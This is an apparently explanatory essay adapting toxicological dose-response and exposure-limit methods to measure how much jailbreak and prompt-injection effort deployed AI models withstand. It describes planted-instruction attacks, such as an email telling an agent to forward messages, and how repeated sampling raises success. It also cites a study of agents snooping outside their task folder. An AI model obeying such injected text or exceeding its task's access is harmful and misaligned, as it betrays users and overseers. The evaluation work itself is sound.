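# Setting Limits on Adversarial Exposure for Deployed AI Models with Dose-Response Methods

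## How toxicologists set exposure limits, and what the method would mean for AI models

An exposure limit is the amount of a harmful substance that regulators think a person can take in, usually every day, without appreciable risk. Regulators use these limits to set rules on pesticide residues in food and contaminants in drinking water. Toxicologists derive most of them from animal tests, because they can rarely dose people on purpose. They measure how often harm appears at each dose, find the dose that causes a small, defined amount of harm, and divide that dose by factors that account for what the test could not show.

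Like exposure to a chemical, attacks on an AI model in public use vary in amount. People try to make chatbots and AI agents do what their developers trained them to refuse, and a person who fails can try again, thousands of times if the service allows it. The chance of a harmful answer tends to rise with the effort. It is an open question whether the toxicologists' procedure could set a limit on attack effort, beyond which a developer would have to strengthen a model's protections or restrict access to it.

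### The four stages of a risk assessment

The current procedure grew out of a disagreement among American regulators. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, recounts it in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), an essay for the newsletter *Elicitation*. Around 1970, laboratories were learning to detect chemicals at parts per billion, and agencies suddenly had to judge hundreds of substances without an agreed method. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration and two other agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different statistical assumptions. Industry and public interest groups both sued.

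Congress ordered the study that became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, wrote in the covering letter that the basic problem was "the incompleteness of data" and that reorganising the agencies would not solve it. The Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) credited the Red Book with the first systematic statement of the field's concepts.

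The Red Book's chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* divides risk assessment into four stages. In the first, hazard identification, assessors determine whether a substance can cause a particular harm. Studies of exposed people give the most convincing evidence, but they are scarce, so assessors rely mostly on animal studies, supplemented by cell tests and by comparing the substance's molecular structure with that of known carcinogens.

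Dose-response assessment then establishes how often the harm occurs at each dose. Animal tests of the period typically gave one group the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group half of that and a third group nothing. Heavy doses make an effect easier to see in a small number of animals. People usually meet far lower ones, so the assessor has to extend the curve downward past the data, and from rats or mice to humans as well. The largest study the committee knew of used 24,000 animals and could still only measure the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators often worried about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. (How harm behaves at such low doses remains in dispute.)

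Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people receive, how often and for how long, and identifies who those people are. A solvent reaches a much higher concentration in a small, badly ventilated room than outdoors, and pregnant women or young children may be more susceptible than the average adult. Risk characterization, the last stage, requires judgement but no new science. It combines the dose-response curve with the exposure estimate to predict how much harm the substance will cause in the population, and states the uncertainties from the earlier stages.

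The committee kept all four stages separate from risk management, the decision about what to do, which also depends on costs, politics and a view on how much risk is acceptable. Bogen thinks AI policy needs the same separation, because when a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much the choice of evaluation method predetermined the conclusion.

### One chemical, from the test to the limit

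In an invented example, toxicologists give a solvent to five groups of 50 rats at daily doses of 0, 15, 50, 150 and 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg). They later find liver damage in 2, 2, 3, 12 and 31 rats, respectively.

The experiment includes an unexposed group because some rats develop liver damage even without exposure. The three cases at 50 mg/kg are statistically indistinguishable from the two in the unexposed group, while the twelve at 150 mg/kg are clearly more. That makes 50 mg/kg the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which is the highest tested dose at which the toxicologists saw no significant increase in harm. Britain's Committee on Toxicity, which advises on chemicals in food and consumer products, points out in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) that risk assessors do not assume a NOAEL is free of effects.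 For example, if a dose harmed 6% of all rats, a group of 50 would still contain no harmed animal about one time in twenty. The NOAEL also depends on which doses the toxicologists chose to test. If they had included a group at 100 mg/kg, the NOAEL might have been 100 mg/kg.

The benchmark dose (BMD) avoids part of this trouble. Toxicologists first choose a small increase in harm, called the benchmark response. Both the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority recommend 10% for effects that an animal either has or lacks. Toxicologists then fit a curve through the data from all five groups and read off the dose that produces that increase, say 80 mg/kg. Because an estimate from 250 rats is uncertain, they usually use the lower end of the statistical interval around it, called the BMDL, say 50 mg/kg. The Committee on Toxicity values the method because it uses all the data, but recommends using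 it alongside the NOAEL rather than replacing it, partly because many older studies have too few dose groups to fit a good curve.

By either route the solvent has a point of departure of 50 mg/kg, the dose from which toxicologists derive the limit. Next come the uncertainty factors, divisors that each cover one gap between the test and the real population. By long convention a factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and another factor of 10 for some people being more sensitive than others:

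50 mg/kg ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg/kg per day

That is the exposure limit. For an adult of 70 kilograms it comes to 35 milligrams a day.

Assessors add factors when the evidence has more gaps. For the insecticide chlorpyrifos, even the lowest dose in the study the EPA used, 1.5 mg/kg, affected the rats, so the study gave no NOAEL. The agency divided that dose by 3 to estimate one and then by 100, which gave 0.005 mg/kg for short-term exposure. It divided by a further 10 to protect infants, children and breastfeeding women.

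The margin of exposure is the same point of departure divided by people's actual exposure, and it doesn't set a limit. If the heaviest users of the solvent take in 0.02 mg/kg a day, their margin is 50 ÷ 0.02, or 2,500. Someone exposed exactly at the limit has a margin of 100. The European authority has used margins for carcinogens that damage genes, and treats a high margin as a sign of low concern.

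### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and anyone harmed is usually someone else.

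In a prompt injection attack, the attacker tries to make a model act against its user by hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to summarise their inbox when one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The agent may follow that instruction because the user's request and the email both reach the model as text. A working draft on AI security policy from Educated Guesswork (2026) concludes that nobody knows how to secure such agents completely, and that any input from a third party makes their behaviour untrustworthy.

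Success at either depends on effort, but many tests don't show this. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that each receive a request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt (an attempt is one adversarial input and the response to it), while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores the two models as equally unsafe. To separate such cases, Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted the share of successful attacks against the computation used, much as a toxicologist plots response against dose, and noted where the share reached one half. With one attack method, the smallest of three models in the Qwen2.5 family reached that point after an average of about 20 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt. The largest, 14 times its size, took about 400 trillion.

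### What stands for what

The proposal puts the model in the place of the test animal and the attack in the place of the chemical.

| In toxicology | For an AI model |
|---|---|
| Organism | The model, with the safeguards around it (filters, rate limits, account bans) |
| Dose | Attack effort spent on the model, in a stated unit such as attempts, computation or money |
| Response | A harmful output of a kind that the testers define beforehand |
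| Unexposed control group | The same model with no attack |
| Animal study | Attacks by testers under controlled conditions |
| Human population | The model in deployment, facing real attackers |
| NOAEL | Highest tested effort with no significant increase in harmful outputs |
| Benchmark dose | Effort at which the fitted curve reaches the benchmark response |
| Uncertainty factors | Divisors for the gaps between test and deployment |
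| Exposure limit | Attack effort acceptable for the deployed model |
| Margin of exposure | Point of departure divided by the estimated real attack effort |

Some published tests already report a response at a given dose, though they don't use those terms. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. One attempt is the smallest dose on that scale, and the figure alone doesn't show how likely the safeguards are to break by the hundredth attempt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money instead. It reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Claude Fable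 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

Control groups matter as much in experiments on models as in experiments on rats. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, borrowed the half-effect dose from pharmacology and applied it to models that repeatedly read their own output. He inserted text of varying length and counted how often a run ended in a different state from a matching run without the insertion. About 40 tokens, or two sentences, were enough to produce a different end state in half of the runs. But two runs of the same prompt without insertions already ended in different states about 35% of the time because of the model's built-in randomness, and the largest effect above that background was about 32 percentage points. Without controls, he would have attributed much of this chance variation to the inserted text. The experiments measured changes of direction, which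 need not be harmful.

The analogy is weaker in two rows of the table, the response and the step from animals to humans. The rat that receives the dose is also the one that falls ill, whereas a model's harmful output injures people outside the model, perhaps much later, or nobody if the attacker does nothing with it. The response in the AI version is therefore one step removed from the harm that a limit is supposed to prevent. In the step from animals to humans, there may be no species difference to allow for, because testers can often attack the same model that the public will use. However, the attackers and their working conditions differ between testing and public use.

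### The other analogy, in which AI is the chemical

Bogen reverses the analogy, treating the AI system as the substance and society as the exposed population. The "forever chemicals" in the essay's title are PFAS, a family of industrial compounds that spread into raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont linked low doses to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence. Harm from AI systems can also build up unnoticed. A rejected job applicant may notice an automated refusal but is unlikely to notice a ranking system that places certain candidates a little lower every time.

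*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea into a research programme. It distinguishes personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use AI tools, from ambient exposure, which also reaches people who have never used a chatbot, for example when an algorithm decides their insurance claim. Dose means how intensively and for how long people use or encounter AI. The paper cautions that AI, unlike most pollutants, can also do good, so the dose-response curve may show benefit at moderate doses and harm only at the extremes.

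The two analogies have little in common beyond their vocabulary. Parikh and colleagues would count a thousand ordinary conversations with a chatbot as a substantial dose, but if dose means attack effort, those conversations contain none. Their limit would restrict how much people use AI, whereas a limit on attack effort would restrict how much attackers can try. The evidence doesn't carry over either, since a model that nobody can jailbreak might still make lonely teenagers dependent on it. The most likely mistake is to mix the two in one calculation, for instance by dividing a benchmark dose from jailbreak tests by 10 "to protect children". That factor allows for children who are more sensitive to a substance, but in a jailbreak test the model receives the dose. From here on, dose means attack effort and the organism is the model.

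A model can also be the exposed organism when there is no attacker. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 200 AI agents through 18 tasks each, much as medical researchers follow a group of nurses for years. The exposure was the agents' own habit of opening files that the task did not require, and the outcome was snooping outside the task folder. Agents that had opened unnecessary files earlier in a task had about twice the odds of later snooping (odds ratio 1.96, 95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz explicitly distinguish their design from research that treats AI as something people are exposed to. They define dose as the frequency or intensity of a behaviour and use it to look for preventable causes, not to set a limit.

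### How much of the procedure exists for AI

No regulator or AI developer is known to use the full procedure. Its parts exist, but mostly in separate fields whose researchers take little notice of one another's work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, found that the field overlooks methods for modelling and measuring risk that other safety disciplines developed over decades. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major regulatory framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Without such a definition, a toxicologist could draw a dose-response curve but would not know which point on it should set the exposure limit.

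Curves of attack success are the best developed part. Besides the work on computation, the Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* gives a model of how the chance of at least one unsafe output grows as an attacker draws more samples. Researchers also have a method for deciding how much testing a given tolerance for risk requires. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who judges an unsafe release to be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts out undecided about the model. For a clean test result to justify release, this regulator needs at least 915 trials if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Only the first number is within reach of present practice.

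Two proposals from July 2026 come closer to a common standard, but by different methods. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives shared misuse thresholds from expected harm. It includes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, but its treatment of biological risk is much less certain because data are scarce. These thresholds apply to a model's capabilities, not to the amount of attack it faces. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a baseline made up entirely of defences that developers already use. Neither proposal takes a point on an attack curve and divides it by factors for what the test left out, which would give a limit on the amount of attack a deployed model may face.

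## Defining the harmful response and the unit of attack effort

Before sending the first attack, testers have to decide what counts as a harmful response and what unit to measure attack effort in. Toxicologists have established conventions for most such decisions. They give doses in milligrams per kilogram, and pathologists largely agree on what liver damage looks like under a microscope. AI testers have few such conventions, and the same attack can rank at the top or the bottom depending on their choices.

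### What counts as a harmful answer

Some responses in toxicology are yes-or-no, such as death or a tumour, and others are graded, such as liver weight. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* explains that toxicologists often write the half-effect dose as LD50 for yes-or-no responses and ED50 for graded ones. The LD50 is the dose that kills half of the animals, and the ED50 is the dose that moves an average measurement halfway between its lower and upper limits.

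AI testers use both yes-or-no and graded measures. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a graded scoring scheme called StrongREJECT. It scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and on how convincing it is, then rescales the average of the two ratings to run from 0 to 1. Testers commonly convert the score to a yes or no by counting anything above 0.5 as a success. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but one more point on either scale would make it a success.

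Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, scored replies from four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The scores fell into two or three clusters: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or beside the point, and harmful answers. More attack effort mostly turned refusals into compliance and did little to make the compliant answers more harmful. A yes-or-no response therefore suits such models fairly well, but it doesn't measure severity, since a convincing insult and a convincing recipe for a poison can both score 1. Testers would need a separate curve for each kind of harm. In one model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the computation needed for a 50% success rate differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime.

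A definition of a harmful response can also be exact but useless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting a reply as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". A more common fault is that some of the attack goals, the supposedly harmful things that testers try to get from the model, aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published jailbreak study and found, among others, a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts succeeded without any attack. In a dose-response study, a rate that high in the unexposed group would be reason to suspect that the harm had been misidentified.

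A definition of a harmful response must also specify whether the answer has to be correct. For harassment the text is itself the harm, as Nguyen and colleagues note, while help with a dangerous activity may matter only if the information is right and usable. The human reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ignored correctness, so malicious code that would not run still counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply. Checking whether a model tried to comply is easier than checking whether its answer is useful, and it errs on the side of caution. However, a limit based on compliance alone would be too strict where models comply but give wrong or unusable answers.

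### Replies, goals and scenarios

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attack success rate is a share of goals, not attacks, and that studies often count a goal as reached if any attempt at it succeeded. They re-examined a comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same model. The new method had 392 replies per goal in which to succeed and the older one had a single reply, which in toxicology would be like comparing two substances at very different doses. Even if each reply has a 1% chance of reaching the goal, the chance that at least one of 392 does so is 98%.

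They also put the 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%, though under a different judge. Much of the apparent success of clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

In a dose-response curve for attacks, the attacker's goal is the closest equivalent of the individual rat, because each goal receives a stated number of attempts and the tester scores it once. Counting replies instead would exaggerate the size of the experiment, because a thousand replies to ten requests resemble one another more than replies to a thousand requests would. Toxicologists studying newborn rats count litters rather than pups for the same reason. For AI agents, the natural unit is the scenario, a complete task with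 a planted instruction, such as an inbox that contains an order to forward a message to a stranger. The tester can often check the outcome directly, in this case by checking whether the agent forwarded the message.

### How the judge's errors grow with the dose

Testers can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so they leave most decisions about whether an attack succeeded to an automatic judge, which may be a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model. In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues compared one judge of each type. They ran eight attacks with 50 harmful requests against three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The keyword judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The language-model judge, Qwen3-30B, followed the StrongREJECT criteria.

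For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, the keyword judge counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), compared with 62.7% for the classifier and 2.7% for the language model. These attacks ranked first of the eight under the keyword judge and last under the language model. The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker. The classifier was more lenient than the language model on these attacks but stricter on another, for which it counted no successes and the language model counted 37.3%. Nobody had checked the accuracy of the language model, Qwen3-30B, at this task, so the true rate for the translation attacks may not be 2.7%.

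A judge can miss harmful replies, and it can flag harmless ones. If a fraction α of replies is truly harmful, the rate it reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of harmful replies flagged × α) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can make two equally safe models appear to differ. In their example, half of each model's replies are harmful, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it labels 60% of one model's replies harmful and 46% of the other's, because it makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each.

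Those figures assume one reply per goal. With more attempts, false positives accumulate. If the judge flags a fraction f of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| Attempts per goal | f = 0.01% | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
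| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If an AI judge wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless replies as harmful, a perfectly safe model will appear to give attackers 63% of their goals at 1,000 attempts per goal. These false successes would form a smooth, believable dose-response curve. Rat studies largely avoid this problem because the pathologist examines each animal once, whatever its dose. Misdiagnoses are therefore about as common in the control group as at the top dose, and the comparison allows for them. An AI judge examines one reply per goal at the lowest dose and a thousand at the highest, so it has more chances to make a mistake as the dose rises. A control group with no attack helps only if it has the same number of replies. Even then, testers can't separate the judge's mistakes from harmful answers that repetition alone produces.

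Both seem to occur. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests, in its original wording, 100 times to Llama 2-7B. With one reply per request, none of the three judges counted any successes. With 100 replies, the success rate was 100% by the keyword judge, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. The researchers' informal reading found about 42%.

Human checks of automatic judges have led to different conclusions about how much false positives inflate attack success rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels for replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and the readers agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22%. One attack, which tries up to 10,000 variants of each request, had the highest success rate in one comparison before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. Beyer and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their reviewers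 upheld 54% to 59% of the flagged replies, but correcting for this lowered the success rates at 50 replies per goal by no more than three percentage points, because most successful goals had several flagged replies and only one had to be harmful. That correction works if the judge's errors are independent, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which several judges agreed with one another and were wrong. For such a request, ten flagged replies may be no better evidence than one.

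At large doses, the judge needs a level of accuracy that is hard to reach and harder to demonstrate. To keep false successes under 5% at 1,000 attempts, a judge with independent errors may wrongly flag at most about 1 in 19,500 harmless replies. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run about 58,000 harmless replies past the judge without an error. If the errors cluster on a few requests, they will affect fewer goals than the formula predicts. It takes less work to have people read the flagged replies and count a goal as achieved only after they confirm one, though they would still miss harmful replies that the judge did not flag.

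### What to count as effort

The dose needs a unit, and there are at least six candidates.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Contact with the model, which the provider can count and cap | Work outside the service, and the strength of each attempt |
| Completions per prompt | The model's randomness | The work of finding the prompt |
| Conversation turns | Attacks that build up over a dialogue | Conversations that the attacker abandoned |
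| Computing power | Automated work, on one scale for different attacks | Human skill and practical limits of hardware |
| Money | Everything the attacker pays for | Price changes, and free or stolen access |
| Expert hours | Skill and persistence | Differences between experts |

Attempts are the most practical unit for a provider. Menon and Cheng (2026) add in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that each call to the model gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker. But an attempt may be a sentence typed in seconds or the product of hours of automated search.

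A completion is one reply to a prompt. Replies vary at random, so an attacker can resend the same prompt to try for a better one. The number of completions can change which model looks safer. Beyer and colleagues found that, with a single completion per goal, one attack method succeeded on 25% of goals against Google's Gemma 3 1B and 32% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 completions per goal, it succeeded on 73% against Gemma and 65% against Llama.

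Conversation turns are harder to interpret because each extra turn also gives the attacker another input. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% within five turns and 35% in one, but *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a higher success rate may come simply from a larger search budget. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) addressed this by capping conversations at five turns and allowing single-turn attacks roughly the same number of model calls.

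Measuring effort in computation puts very different attacks on one scale, and it can change how they rank. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested two attacks against the model Qwen3-4B and found that one that rewrites its prompts achieved 98% of goals within ten attempts, while one that uses ready-made templates achieved 86%. But to achieve half of the goals, the template attack needed 21 trillion operations and the rewriting attack needed 31 trillion.

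Computation also depends on the size of the model under attack, because a larger model needs more operations for every reply. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a twentyfold rise in computation between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but dividing by model size reduces the rise to about 1.4-fold. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore came from the extra computation needed to run a bigger model. Beyer and colleagues divided by model size when they compared models directly.

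Money can combine computing, accounts and labour in one figure, as in FAR.AI's finding that some safeguards broke for under $300. But if computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy a larger attack next year, and an attacker with stolen accounts pays less than the tester did. Expert hours would suit attacks that depend on human ingenuity. *M2S* (2025) cites work in which people using multi-turn conversations achieved over 70% of the goals on a standard benchmark, while the same defences held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. It notes that the human attacks took a lot of labour and time but doesn't give the number of hours, and no published curve seems to measure effort in expert hours.

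Menon and Cheng try to build effort into the success rate itself. Each success starts with a score of 1 and loses a penalty that grows with the square of the extra calls to the model:

score = 1 − 0.2 × (extra calls ÷ maximum extra calls)²

A failure scores 0. One attack on the model Zephyr had a conventional success rate of 60% and a cost-aware rate of 48%. The rate fell by the full penalty of one fifth on Zephyr and on the two other models because the attack used its whole budget of 20 rounds every time. For this attack, the adjusted score therefore contains no information about how early the successes came. The penalty is also the same for a success at the end of a 20-round budget as for one at the end of a 250-round budget. A dose-response curve keeps effort and success on separate axes, so nobody has to choose a penalty.

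### Many weak attempts or a few strong ones

Toxicologists have long had to ask whether a little poison for a long time equals a lot for a short time. Fritz Haber, the German chemist who developed poison gas in the First World War, proposed that the harm depends on concentration multiplied by time. For a given effect:

C × t = constant

Under Haber's rule, breathing half the concentration for twice as long would do the same damage. The rule holds for some substances. In *Long-term field-realistic exposure to a next-generation pesticide, flupyradifurone, impairs honey bee behaviour*, the researchers plotted the lethal daily dose for bees against time on logarithmic scales. They estimated a slope of −1.13 (95% interval −1.49 to −0.7), which is compatible with the −1 that the rule predicts.

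For certain carcinogens, long exposure does more harm than Haber's product predicts. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids* gives the general form C × tⁿ = constant, in which an exponent above 1 represents this effect. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* gives another version that subtracts a threshold from the concentration, so that exposure below the threshold causes no harm however long it lasts.

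In an attack, an attempt's chance of success can replace concentration, and the number of attempts can replace time. Haber's rule then holds approximately if attempts are independent and all goals are equally hard. For example, a thousand attempts per goal with a 0.1% chance each achieve 63% of goals, while ten attempts per goal with a 10% chance each achieve 65%.

But real goals differ in difficulty. Suppose a weak attack has a 10% chance on one goal in a hundred and no chance on the rest. Its average chance is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts will reach only 1% of the goals. This resembles the threshold version of the rule. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they prepared attacks on a small model and reused them on a larger one. Success rose quickly, then levelled off at about 15%. An attacker who learns from each refusal makes later attempts stronger, which corresponds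 to an exponent above 1. A provider that bans suspicious accounts lowers the exponent.

Whether weak attempts can replace strong ones also depends on the unit of effort. On Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues reached 46% of goals by sending plain requests 50 times each, and 65% by sending them 1,000 times. With prompts optimised by an algorithm, they reached 84% in 50 completions, so the optimised prompts were far more effective per attempt. But the optimisation took 250 steps, each using about as much computation as 92 completions, or some 23,000 completions in all. The 1,000 plain requests therefore used less than a twentieth of the computation. Combining the two methods often worked best. Across several attacks, adding repeated sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation.

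### Relative potency and crossing curves

When people take in several related chemicals at once, toxicologists can convert the doses into an equivalent dose of one reference chemical. They give each of the other chemicals a relative potency factor, which is the reference's benchmark dose divided by that chemical's. One milligram of a chemical with a factor of 10 counts as ten milligrams of the reference. Assessors have used such factors for dioxins and organophosphorus compounds, according to *Combined Exposure to Multiple Mycotoxins*. A similar conversion would be convenient for AI providers, who could express every kind of attack in standard attempts and set a single limit.

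The method requires the curves to be parallel on a logarithmic dose scale, so that each is the other shifted sideways. The ratio of benchmark doses is then the same at whatever level of harm the toxicologist chooses, as *A Method for Comparing the Impact on Carcinogenicity of Tobacco Products* explains. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* describes this case as "central but rare". In a common family of S-shaped curves, parallel curves must have the same maximum and steepness. *Is Mixtures' Additivity Supported by Empirical Data?* reports that the ratio of equally harmful doses of the industrial chemicals PFOS and 6:2 FTS in zebrafish embryos varied with the level of response. Some researchers do not calculate a factor in such cases. In the vaccine experiments of *Testing S. sonnei GMMA with and without Aluminium Salt-Based Adjuvants*, the researchers made no comparison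 if the lines were not parallel.

Attack curves can cross, which is a worse problem than not being parallel. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the paper that introduced the SABER forecasting method, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. With one attempt per request, ADV-LLM did better than Augmentation. By 15 attempts Augmentation had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts Augmentation succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Because the curves cross, no fixed factor converts attempts with one attack into equivalent attempts with the other. A test limited to one attempt per request would also misidentify which attack is more effective when an attacker can make many.

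The ranking of defences can also reverse as attack effort grows. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, under one attack, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was easier to break than the original at low computation but harder at high computation. Nguyen and colleagues report another reversal between attacks. On Vicuna, one attack led another by 64% to 32%, then trailed it by 16% to 66% after the budgets changed. However, they also cut the first attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

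Without a common factor, testers have to keep a separate curve for each attack. To set a limit, they could take the highest curve at each level of effort, assuming that an attacker will choose the method that works best at that level.

### A rule for stating the measurement

Testers should be able to put the response and the dose into one statement that a stranger could act on without asking questions. For an invented test it might read:

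> The harmful response is the share of 200 listed malware goals for which a human reader confirms that at least one of N replies gives usable help. N is the number of independent attempts with a named attack, each in a new conversation at the provider's default settings.

The record behind it should give the exact versions of the model, attack and judge, the rule for stopping early, and the computation and money spent per attempt. It should also include results for the same goals with N plain requests and no attack. Nguyen and colleagues ask for most of these details. Chouldechova and colleagues would add the judge's error rates for each model and each attack separately, since a judge that is reliable for one model or attack may be unreliable for another.

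## Fitting the curve of attack success against effort

Testers measure attack success at a few levels of effort and fit a curve to estimate it at other levels. Choosing a curve commits them to a view of why some attacks succeed and others fail. Toxicologists have argued over such choices for decades, and AI researchers have had a similar argument since 2024.

### One chance per attempt

The simplest assumption is that every attempt on every goal has the same chance of success, p, and that no attempt affects the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker reaches the goal unless every attempt fails:

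success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the attacker succeeds within 100 attempts 63% of the time and within 300 attempts 95% of the time.

Toxicologists call this the one-hit model and have used it mainly for cancer. They assume that each unit of a carcinogen has a small, independent chance of damaging a cell, and that one hit is enough to start a tumour. Because a chemical dose doesn't come in countable attempts, they write the formula as 1 − e^(−qd), where d is the dose and q is the rate of hits per unit of dose. For small p the two versions are nearly identical, since (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN).

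At low effort the curve is almost a straight line, so doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the attacker's chance of success. The curve then flattens as it approaches 100%, because under this model an attacker who keeps trying eventually achieves any goal.

### Tolerance distributions

Toxicologists often start from the opposite assumption, that the animals differ and luck plays no part. Each rat has a tolerance, the lowest dose that would harm it. The dose-response curve then shows the share of rats whose tolerance is at or below each dose. The curve is steeper when the rats' tolerances are more alike.

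Most commonly used curves are based on one of these two ideas. The formulas below leave out harm that occurs without exposure.

| Curve | Share harmed at dose d | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 1 − e^(−qd) | Each unit of dose has the same independent chance of causing harm |
| Multistage | 1 − e^(−(q₁d + q₂d² + …)) | Harm requires several changes in turn, and the dose can bring about each of them |
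| Probit | Φ((ln d − μ) / σ) | The logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal distribution, whose cumulative curve is Φ |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (d₅₀/d)^h) | The logarithms of the tolerances follow a logistic distribution, which has fatter tails |
| Hill | max × d^h / (d₅₀^h + d^h) | The same shape with a ceiling, originally a description of oxygen binding to haemoglobin |

In the last two formulas, d₅₀ is the dose with half the maximum effect and h sets the steepness. The probit and log-logistic curves are hard to tell apart in the middle but differ in the tails, where few experiments have enough animals to show which is right.

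A model with several safeguards can still have a one-hit curve. For example, if a filter sits in front of a model that also refuses harmful requests, and a single attempt has to get past both, the two chances multiply into one smaller p and the curve keeps its one-hit shape. The curve would bend upward, as the multistage curve does, only if the attacker could first find a way past the filter and then reuse it in later attempts.

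Toxicologists can't easily tell whether a rat died because it was unusually sensitive or because it was unlucky, since they can't repeat a lethal test on the same rat. AI testers can start a fresh conversation after each attempt and attack the same goal thousands of times, which lets them estimate p separately for each goal. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of their 159 harmful requests for every combination of attack, model and judge. Both explanations can hold in such data, because the number of attempts needed to achieve a particular goal depends on chance, and p also differs between goals.

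Differences in difficulty between goals flatten the average curve. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half of the goals and no chance on the other half. The first attempt succeeds on 10% of goals, the same as if every goal had a 10% chance. After ten attempts, the attacker has achieved 45% of the mixed goals, compared with 65% if all goals were equally difficult. The attacker achieves the easy goals early, so later attempts go increasingly to hard ones. For the same reason, if attempts are independent, the success rate on mixed goals can never exceed the rate on equally difficult goals with the same first-attempt success rate.

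### The published figures for Claude Opus 4.5

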